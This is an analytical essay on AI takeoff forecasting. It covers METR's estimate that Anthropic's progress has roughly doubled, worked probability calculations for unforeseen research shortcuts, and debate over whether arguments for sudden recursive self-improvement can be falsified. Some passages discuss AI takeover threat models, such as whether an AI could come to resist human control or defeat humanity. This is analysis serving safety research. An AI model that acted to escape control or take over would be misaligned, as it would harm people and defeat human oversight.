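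Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on an AI news site, reports that METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

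AI Impacts measures a jump in progress by how many years ahead of trend it is, and counts it as large if it is at least a hundred years ahead. A company that makes two years of progress in one is one year ahead. Anthropic's progress is therefore an important acceleration that a straight-line forecast would have missed, but it is far too small to count as a sudden gain.

METR attributes the current acceleration mainly to AI doing research work, a mechanism I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s, long before anyone could measure it. METR's staff guess that it accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though they think other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

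The AI involved also seems to have used familiar methods. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training a model, so Anthropic's models are less likely to have found a revolutionary way to train their successors. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check whether one unexpected method produced much of the gain.

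In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, works out how much AI must be helping. Cotra starts from effective compute, the amount of training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms used to supply half the progress, they must now supply one and a half times the old total, so they have to improve three times as fast. If they used to supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the acceleration.

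Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that research output depends equally on labour and on computation for experiments:

output = √(labour × computation).

With computation unchanged, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Each improvement also uses up some of the easier ideas, so the labour must keep growing to hold the faster pace. Cotra estimates very roughly ten times the labour, as if every researcher could do ten days of work each day. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure of about 12.

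The assumption of equal importance has a large effect on the answer. The first step would require 8 to 27 times as much labour if labour counted for a third of the total instead of half, but about 3 to 5 times as much if it counted for two thirds. So outsiders know the increase in research labour much less precisely than METR's twofold estimate might suggest.

### Forecasts for 2026

Even forecasters who expected this mechanism to operate may have underestimated it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. If METR's central figure is right, the increase in speed was three to six times as large as Greenblatt expected. If the true factor is closer to 1.3, which METR does not rule out, Greenblatt's range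 was correct.

Mowshowitz reckons that progress was also several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Cotra thinks the measured pace is faster than most outside researchers had projected. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had raised an estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15 percent to just under 30.

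More information did not remove the problem. Anthropic published a risk report in August, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's result than by other people's surprise at it, and pointed out that an Anthropic document from six weeks earlier had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. People at the AI companies had been saying publicly that progress was accelerating. Outsiders had some reason to discount those statements as self-interested, but this time the insiders were more accurate.

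These misses support the conclusion that recent AI forecasts have been too low, but they give much less support to Yudkowsky's 2008 explanation. The Victorians he described failed to imagine nanotechnology, whereas the forecasters of 2026 had imagined AI researchers in detail but made numerical estimates that were too low.

### Where unknown methods enter a takeoff model

Takeoff models rarely have a separate term for methods nobody has thought of, but the trends they use can include the effects of such methods. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* asks whether improvements in software alone could keep accelerating. It finds plausible ways around two familiar obstacles, limited computing power and slow training runs, partly because better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training and could continue to do so.

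A forecast that assumes steady gains in efficiency covers more than known methods. In 2016 nobody could have listed the Transformer as a future invention, but anyone who projected steady gains was in effect counting on discoveries of that kind, since earlier ones had helped to produce the trend. An extended trend therefore includes unforeseen methods at the rate people have been finding them, and omits only any increase in that rate when a smarter mind takes over the search. The argument's objection to extrapolation is therefore too broad.

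Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" to cover an explosion, a process that only multiplies the speed of progress, and gains that quickly fizzle out. A modeller can then give each outcome a probability instead of assuming that self-improvement must lead to an explosion.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* includes a simpler model inspired by the AI Futures Project's. Thomas Kwa, who designed the simpler model, calculated that AI would do 99 percent of AI research by around 2032. Models of this kind calculate a date from assumptions about computing power, research labour and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A surprising method could change the date only by changing one of those inputs, for example by making new ideas easier to find.

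Nine months later, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implied superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounded. Her calculation and Kwa's use similar inputs, and neither includes "magic". New data and different assumptions about familiar quantities were enough to shift the forecast by years.

Ho, of Epoch AI, uses his judgement to allow for unknown methods. He guesses there is a 15 percent chance of a hundred-thousandfold improvement in software within a year. This guess is about what an AI researcher could achieve by any means, so it already includes methods he can't name. A forecaster who added an allowance for unknown methods to Ho's figure would count some of them twice.

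### Adding a catch-all

A forecaster can also make the allowance explicit. Suppose the question is whether takeoff, once it begins, will take less than a year, and the known mechanisms give this a 10 percent chance. The forecaster suspects that the list of mechanisms is incomplete and sets aside 15 percent as a catch-all, a share of probability reserved for possibilities nobody has described. If one of those possibilities turns out to be a powerful shortcut, the forecaster guesses that the chance of so fast a takeoff is 50 percent. The other 85 percent keeps the original estimate:

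0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 50% = 8.5% + 7.5% = 16%.

The list of obstacles is presumably incomplete too. Suppose the forecaster sets aside another 15 percent for an unknown obstacle that would make a takeoff within a year impossible. That leaves 70 percent for the original estimate:

0.70 × 10% + 0.15 × 50% + 0.15 × 0% = 7% + 7.5% = 14.5%.

This treats shortcuts and obstacles as separate cases. If an unknown obstacle could also block a takeoff that a shortcut would otherwise cause, the forecaster should instead multiply the 16 percent by 0.85, which gives 13.6 percent.

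The two catch-alls are the same size, yet the shortcuts add 6 points and the obstacles remove only 1.5. The difference arises because an estimate of 10 percent has 90 points of room above it and only 10 below, not because good surprises are more common. Almost any doubt about the estimate will therefore raise it.

The opposite happens to someone who starts out confident. If the known mechanisms give a 60 percent chance, the catch-all for shortcuts lowers it to 58.5 percent, because the chance under that catch-all is only 50 percent. Adding the catch-all for obstacles lowers it further, to 49.5 percent. A person who accepts the naive extrapolation from METR's findings may well start that high, and should become less sure of a fast takeoff after allowing for the unforeseen.

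For the forecaster who starts at 10 percent, the result depends heavily on the size of the catch-all for shortcuts and the chance of a takeoff within a year if a shortcut exists. The table varies these two guesses and keeps the 15 percent for obstacles fixed.

| Share set aside for shortcuts | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 10.5% | 12% |
| 15% | 10% | 14.5% | 19% |
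| 30% | 11.5% | 20.5% | 29.5% |

None of these inputs is obviously unreasonable, and the answers run from slightly below the original estimate to almost three times as high.

Grace's historical data don't justify the 15 percent. She found that large jumps made up about 14 percent of the progress in the technologies she studied, but that is a share of progress, in technologies chosen because they seemed likely to jump. The catch-all is the probability that a forecaster's list lacks something decisive, so the similarity of the two numbers is a coincidence. The tournament's record doesn't justify the figure either, because test scores that superforecasters thought unlikely are different from methods nobody had described.

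The 50 percent is harder still to justify. Estimating it from past cases would require several takeoffs in which a smarter mind found an unforeseen shortcut, and there has never been one. The catch-all may also overlap with the original estimate. If the 10 percent already reflects past rates of algorithmic discovery, and such discoveries make up a third of the 15 percent, only 10 points are left for shortcuts and the total falls from 14.5 to 12.5 percent.

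The forecasting record better supports widening the ranges for mechanisms already on the list. Suppose the original 10 percent came from a middling guess about how much AI labour speeds up research. A low guess would give 4 percent, and a high one 30 percent. A forecaster who thinks the low and high guesses are equally likely, and has no firm reason to prefer the middle one, should say 17 percent. That exceeds the 16 percent from the catch-all for shortcuts, without assuming any unknown method.

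The 4 and 30 percent are invented for the example, but forecasters can check the range behind these figures. Comparing Greenblatt's 1.15 to 1.3 with METR's 1.9 shows how far a careful estimate of AI's research labour can miss, and forecasters can repeat the comparison when METR next measures. They have no such comparison for checking the size of a catch-all.

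## The charge that the argument cannot be tested

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. A catch-all seems to fail this standard, because no observation could show that an undescribed method does not exist. Yudkowsky came close to conceding this in 2013. Several critics have said that his reasoning cannot be tested, though they don't all mean the same thing by that.

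### Newton and the iPhone

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), imagines bringing Isaac Newton from the late 17th century to the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, and handing him an iPhone. The phone plays church music he knows and shows him his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton had split white light with a prism and invented calculus, but he never separated chemistry from alchemy, and he lived long before anyone understood electricity. Brooks doubts that Newton could explain even roughly how the phone works.

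Newton could not work out the phone's limits, either. He might expect it to work forever, as a prism does, not knowing that it needs charging. Since it gives light without fire, he might wonder whether it could also turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks we are in the same position with any technology far enough beyond our own. Once a technology looks like magic, he writes, anything one says about it is "no longer falsifiable". When he questions fears about AI with general abilities, people tell him that he doesn't understand how powerful it will be. He answers that this is not an argument, and that everything in the universe has limits.

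But Newton could test both of his guesses. He could refute the first by leaving the phone on for a few days and the second by holding it against a piece of lead. Claims about the phone are as falsifiable as claims about a prism, even if he doesn't understand the phone, because he has it in his hand. Claims about a future AI are harder to test because nobody has the AI yet and because the claims often come with no date or limit. In 2017 Brooks could point out that AI research had produced nothing very general. By late 2026 people could test AI systems on unsolved problems, which puts them closer to Newton's position with the phone in his hand.

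Brooks is right that "you don't understand how powerful it will be" cannot establish that AI will have any particular power or gain it at any particular speed. Newton's ignorance would lead him to underestimate the phone in some ways and overestimate it in others. But Brooks's own premise, that people cannot work out the limits of a sufficiently advanced technology, is close to the first step of the argument he rejects. He also thinks people are probably underestimating AI's long-term prospects. He compares it to GPS, whose early engineers could not have imagined a receiver in a wristwatch. The first satellites went up in 1978, and the American military first used the system to guide munitions, its intended purpose, in 1991. The later, surprising uses took decades to arrive.

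Brooks also puts his own claims to the kind of test he wants from others. He made a set of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and was still publishing scorecards for them in January 2026.

### An appeal that cranks make too

A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post on "magic" accepted that people have done things their ancestors thought impossible. But the reader called this fact "neither here nor there" because we are bad at predicting which seemingly impossible feats will happen, and added that crackpots everywhere use it to defend their own claims. For example, an inventor could use Yudkowsky's point about the Victorians to defend a perpetual motion machine.

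This is a complaint about evidence more than about falsifiability. A fact that supports everybody's claim equally gives us no reason to prefer any of them. To see how much damage this does, suppose that people today consider 100 feats impossible, and that each independently has a 5 percent chance of happening within a century. A crank who backs one particular feat has a 5 percent chance of being right. Someone who predicts only that at least one of the 100 will happen is almost certain to be right:

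1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

Yudkowsky's conclusion lies between these two. He doesn't name a feat, but he needs one that speeds up self-improvement, and most surprises would not. If only 4 of the 100 feats would help an AI improve itself, the chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 percent. The reader's objection is therefore stronger when fewer surprises are relevant, and we can't learn how many are relevant from a general history of surprises.

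Another reader thought that prophets in 1900 would have got some limits right, and quoted the physicist Arthur Eddington, who saw no hope for any theory that conflicts with the second law of thermodynamics. That law lets us dismiss perpetual motion without waiting a century. Physics also limits how fast an AI could improve, but too loosely to rule out a takeoff within a year. So the crank comparison is unfair to Yudkowsky in one respect, because his prediction has not already failed a test that we trust, though it still needs evidence of its own.

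### Silence about earlier systems

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a more demanding version of the charge. Their paper, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think it would be unreasonable to ask Yudkowsky and Soares for an example of an unfriendly superintelligence. But they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences, so that people can't test it on earlier systems.

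They criticize the claim that AIs trained by current methods will develop alien goals and kill everyone. They compare it to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everybody. The cookies are consistent with a plot, but the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares have declared each new finding compatible with what they believed all along.

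The comparison with the coworker does not carry over well to takeoff. Almost everyone has eaten a coworker's cookies and hardly anyone has been harmed, so we have good grounds for starting from a very low probability of harm. We have no similar track record for takeoff, because nobody has watched a mind much smarter than ours try to improve itself.

The demand for predictions about earlier systems does apply to this argument, and its first two steps yield such predictions. If better methods exist and smarter minds find them in ways we can't foresee, then as AI systems become more capable, they should find more and more methods that experts missed. By late 2026 they had done so in mathematics and cryptography. If they had only repeated what experts already knew, both steps would look weaker.

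The charge does apply to the last step, that the gains come suddenly. Someone who thinks the big shortcuts lie beyond some threshold of ability can accept any amount of gradual progress below it, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows where such a threshold is. Barnett and colleagues object that most technologies develop incrementally. They see a long continuum between an AI that cannot resist human control and one that could defeat humanity, and they place Microsoft in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down and it could not easily take over the world. Incremental development is a fair starting expectation, but we can't infer from it how long AI will spend in the middle of the continuum, which is what people disagree about.

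One reader replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum that many arguments about AI risk are necessarily logical, and that the behaviour in question may not appear until systems are very capable. This reply defends only claims that follow from definitions, and Step 1 comes fairly close to being one. Logic alone can't settle whether better training methods exist, or whether slow experiments hold back a mind that looks for them.

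A more common reply is that it is easier to predict where something will end up than how it will get there. Barnett had already called this a "cop-out" in a discussion of the communications strategy that MIRI (2024), Yudkowsky's research institute, published that May. Other participants defended the reply with examples. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour, because its chance of surviving that long is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or roughly one in a quintillion.

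Another participant answered that people who really know where something will end up usually also know something about how it will get there. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where to look for it next month. The example of the atom supports this answer. The half-life that makes us sure the atom will decay within the hour also implies that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute, which anyone can check.

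A better example for the defenders, also from that discussion, is Leonardo da Vinci, who concluded from watching birds that people could fly. He was right four centuries early, and he could not have predicted the stages in between. But birds showed him only that flight was possible. Similarly, the human brain shows that a mind can learn with far less computation than today's AI models use, but we can't infer from it whether machines will reach that efficiency in a month or over decades.

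### A claim that no observation can refute

These complaints rest on a point of logic. Karl Popper, who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific claim, held that no finite set of observations can refute a purely existential claim, a claim that something exists at some unspecified place and time. A million black ravens cannot refute the claim that there is a white raven, because the white one may be in the next valley or may hatch next century. A single white raven would prove the claim. It would also refute the opposite claim, that there are no white ravens, which no number of black ravens can prove.

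No number of failed searches can disprove the claim that some shortcut exists that a smarter mind will find, because the shortcut may lie outside what was searched.

A participant in the MIRI discussion found several more such claims in an early blog post by the institute, from 2007, including that an AI can get money, be charismatic, and prove the Riemann hypothesis. The participant remarked that a 2025 model with no charm would not have refuted the claim that an AI can be charismatic. In November 2026 an AI did prove the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody could have refuted that claim during the 19 years before the proof, yet it was true, so a claim is not false just because nobody can refute it. But the claim would not have helped anyone in 2010 estimate how long the proof would take.

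Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued the defenders' side in a 2021 discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He imagined an algorithm, unlike current ones, that could reason about science as well as a person without enormous amounts of computation. He held that whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, and he saw no reason to expect a world with one to look different beforehand from a world without one.

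That is too strong if anyone is looking for the algorithm. Say a forecaster gives it a 50 percent chance of existing, and thinks that if it does exist, researchers have a 10 percent chance of finding it each year. The chance that they would miss it for ten years running is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. After ten years without success, the forecaster's probability should be

0.35 / (0.35 + 1) ≈ 26%.

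Nobody has refuted anything, but the algorithm has become about half as likely.

The words "that a smarter mind will find" block this reasoning. If today's researchers have no chance of finding the shortcut, its probability is still 50 percent after ten years of failure, or after a thousand. Failures count as evidence against it only once the searchers are smart enough to have a chance, and only if the defender has said in advance how smart that is. In 2008 the answer made no practical difference, but smarter searchers now arrive every few months, so a defender who still won't give one is open to Barnett's complaint.

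### Putting limits on the claim

To make the raven claim testable, someone has to name a place and a time. It takes one visit to find out whether there is a white raven at the Tower of London this morning. A claim about shortcuts needs a domain, a date and a minimum size, as well as a record of what people expected. One such version would be:

*Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, an AI system will propose a training method that nobody on a panel of twenty AI researchers had listed in advance. Within six months of its first use, this method alone will cut the computation needed to match GPT-5 on a fixed set of tests by a factor of at least 100.*

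A gain of this size would be hard to mistake for ordinary progress. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold each year, which is a factor of about 3.2 over six months. The top of his range is fiftyfold a year, or a factor of about 7 over six months. The panel's lists make it possible to tell an unforeseen method from a familiar one that worked unusually well. An auditor with access to the companies' records would have to judge the result, because a company might keep such a method secret, and outsiders would then wrongly conclude that the prediction had failed.

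If 2029 ends without such a method, this version is false, and the more general argument is somewhat weakened but not refuted. Someone might give the general argument a 20 percent chance of being right, and think the dated version has a 30 percent chance of coming true if the general argument is right and a 2 percent chance if it is wrong. On these invented figures, a failed prediction would lower their confidence in the general argument only to about 15 percent, while a successful one would raise it to about 79 percent.

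| Result by the end of 2029 | Calculation | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| The method appears | 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.016) | 79% |
| No such method appears | 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.784) | 15% |

A success would nearly settle the matter, but a failure would lower the argument's probability by only 5 percentage points, because the defender can plausibly say that AI was not yet smart enough. Starting the three years at an agreed level of ability would remove that excuse. For example, they could begin when METR first reports that AI can make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. A defender might then give the claim an 80 percent chance of coming true if the argument is right, and a failure would lower the argument's probability from 20 percent to about 5 percent. The drawback is that nobody knows when the test will start.

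Yudkowsky asked for something similar in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposing that each side write down curves relating investment to returns so that they could state formally which assumptions history had already falsified. An unforeseen shortcut would show up as a departure from these curves, which observers could at least measure.

### When the rival is no easier to test

Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, argued with Barnett in the MIRI discussion and then met him to talk it over. Kokotajlo concluded that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. On his account, calling a theory unfalsifiable means that it and some rival make the same predictions. The rival is then equally untested, so it would be a mistake to reject the first theory as unfalsifiable and keep the rival. The right complaint, in his view, is that MIRI's theories of doom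 and the more hopeful theories unfortunately make the same predictions until it is nearly too late.

Another participant denied that the relation is symmetrical, giving the example of the belief that Jesus will come again. If he came tomorrow, that would refute the people who say he never will, but if he didn't, neither side would be refuted. Kokotajlo replied that the believers must give some small probability to his coming tomorrow, so every day without an appearance counts slightly against them.

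The two were answering different questions. Popper's standard applies to single claims. By that standard, "no sudden gain will ever happen" is testable because one sudden gain would refute it, while no observation could refute "a sudden gain will happen someday." Kokotajlo wanted to know which evidence would help us choose between two views, which depends on what their holders expect to see. If one forecaster expects a jump in AI ability in 40 percent of years and another expects one in 10 percent, a year without a jump favours the second by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1, and five such years in a row by about 7.6 to 1. A year with a jump favours the first by 4 to 1. The two views are not equally untested, because each year's outcome is evidence for one over the other.

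They are equally untested only if the first forecaster expects no jumps until AI crosses a threshold. Kokotajlo's reply does keep a smooth record from counting against that version, but then a surprising record can't count in its favour either. Another participant cited the rule of probability behind this: if making an observation would raise your confidence in a theory, failing to make it has to lower your confidence. So anyone who cites the AI discoveries of 2026 as support for a sudden takeoff has to admit that their absence would have been evidence against one.

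Kokotajlo thought that talk of falsifiability is still useful for judging people, because fortune-tellers avoid predictions that might embarrass them, while good forecasters look for bets. He rated MIRI above the average intellectual on this measure but below some others who worry about AI, and said that he and Barnett both had more concrete records than Yudkowsky. Barnett would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo described those views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, so it seems that a person can hold views of this kind and still make predictions that could prove them wrong.

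### Odds without refutation

Most of these calculations assume that evidence can count against a claim without refuting it. Christiano assumed the same when he said that worldviews usually don't get falsified "so much as modestly undermined". That seems right, and it means an argument can have value even if no single observation could refute it.

But keeping track of odds is not enough. Gelman (2015), in *Gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation*, objected to a news report in which trust in a theory slides between 0 and 100 percent as new information arrives. Gelman and fellow statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that the most successful Bayesian statistics doesn't work this way. Statisticians also have to check whether a model fits the data at all, and may need to throw it out. The odds between sudden and smooth progress could swing for years while both views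 were wrong, for instance because progress was about to stall.

Forecasters also have no clear way to update the probability of the catch-all. They need to know how likely an observation would be if the hypothesis were true, and nobody can say what to expect from "something nobody has described". The 30 percent in the dated version had to be invented for this reason. The reply about odds only helps people who have first committed to what they expect to see.

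### A straight line through anything

Defenders of sudden gains sometimes make the same charge against the opposing view. One reader of Alexander's essay on takeoff speeds shared Yudkowsky's complaint that someone can always make an abrupt event look smooth afterwards by choosing a measure, group or period that roughly fits a straight line, and therefore found Christiano's view useless.

If someone can choose from 20 independent measures, each with a one in five chance of looking smooth despite a real jump, the chance that at least one looks smooth is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent. But this applies only to someone who chooses the measure afterwards, and Christiano was willing to choose beforehand. In another of the 2021 discussions, he asked Yudkowsky to guess what a graph of chess programs' strength over time looked like, and whether the arrival of neural networks produced a noticeable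 jump in it.

Yudkowsky didn't treat the view that progress is smooth as irrefutable either. In a conversation with Christiano that November, he cited EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames. If the report was true, he wrote, it struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" about a part of AI where DeepMind had made a substantial effort. Two weeks earlier he had described another result as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. Once people choose the measure of progress in advance, the smooth view is easier to refute than the argument from "magic", because a single large jump would count heavily against it.

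### The prediction they could not find

The Olympiad bet did not let Yudkowsky risk much on his view, since he too thought a gold medal unlikely. Christiano explained in a footnote to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that the two men had also looked for claims Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could make a confident prediction that would surprise other people. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

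Yudkowsky did name some outcomes that he thought likelier if Christiano was right, including fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends, and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn that much, and he expected a $10 trillion model only after people had faced the main danger from AI. He was happy to bet on economic growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until growth leapt from under 10 percent in one year to something like 50 percent in the next, and by then the money might be of little use to him. Christiano suggested less extreme questions, such as whether anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run.

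They found so little to bet on because their forecasts for the near future were alike. Yudkowsky described his story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Until then, both tended to expect existing trends to continue. This supports Kokotajlo's point that the rival views were equally untested. It also supports Barnett's complaint, because in 2021 Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of sudden gains, could not name an early observation that he was sure of and Christiano doubted.

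But most of the outcomes they discussed concerned money and economic growth, which are only distantly related to shortcuts in AI research. In 2021 nobody could measure how much AI contributed to improving AI. METR has since begun to measure this, so people can look for evidence that bears much more directly on the argument.

### Observations that would count

We can test the claim that a smarter agent's methods are unforeseeable by tracking whether experts get better at anticipating them. Before an AI starts on a problem, specialists could list every approach they think might work, and later check whether the successful one was on the list. Admiral Chester Nimitz made an informal check of this sort after the Second World War, when he said that American war games had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. If a growing share of AI discoveries turned out to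 be on the experts' lists, or if the hints that Gowers proposed counting became fewer, confidence in step 1 should fall. Asking experts how surprised they feel is a poorer test, because after 2026 many mathematicians may no longer be surprised by anything an AI proves, even when they could not have predicted its method.

The NanoGPT speedrun can help test whether better methods remain to be found by thinking, because the contest is small and people know it thoroughly. METR estimates that each further 1 percent improvement costs roughly $2,500. If AI agents cut that to $25 and kept it there for a hundred more improvements, training time would fall to about 37 percent of its present level (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and step 2 would look stronger, at least for small models. Step 2 would look weaker if the price rose steeply for people and machines alike, or if methods that AI found in small runs kept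 failing in large ones.

Researchers could test whether surprises speed up progress on balance by comparing the progress AI research makes with what its inputs would explain. Under the formula that Cotra used, nine times the labour with the same computation should triple research output. If output rose fivefold instead, unforeseen shortcuts might account for the remaining factor of about 1.7. If output only doubled, unforeseen obstacles might be outweighing the shortcuts. Researchers would have to fix the weights on labour and computation beforehand, because if labour counts for two thirds of the total instead of half, the same increase in labour explains a factor of 4.3 and leaves little of the fivefold rise unexplained. They would also have to trace the excess to particular methods, since an error in measuring labour would look the same.

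How sudden the gains are depends on how they are distributed. An auditor with access to a company's records could list the improvements behind a year of progress and the size of each. The list would be evidence against step 4 if it contained hundreds of small improvements, and evidence for it if one or two had supplied most of the year's progress within a few months, especially if an AI had found them.

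Developers could also test Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI will already have found most of the shortcuts. They could take an improvement that their newest model discovered and give the previous model the same problem, with ten times the budget and no access to the answer. If the older model usually succeeded, the shortcuts would be spread out as Christiano expects. If it failed however much they spent, and the same happened for many improvements at once, that would be evidence of the tight clusters that a sudden gain requires.
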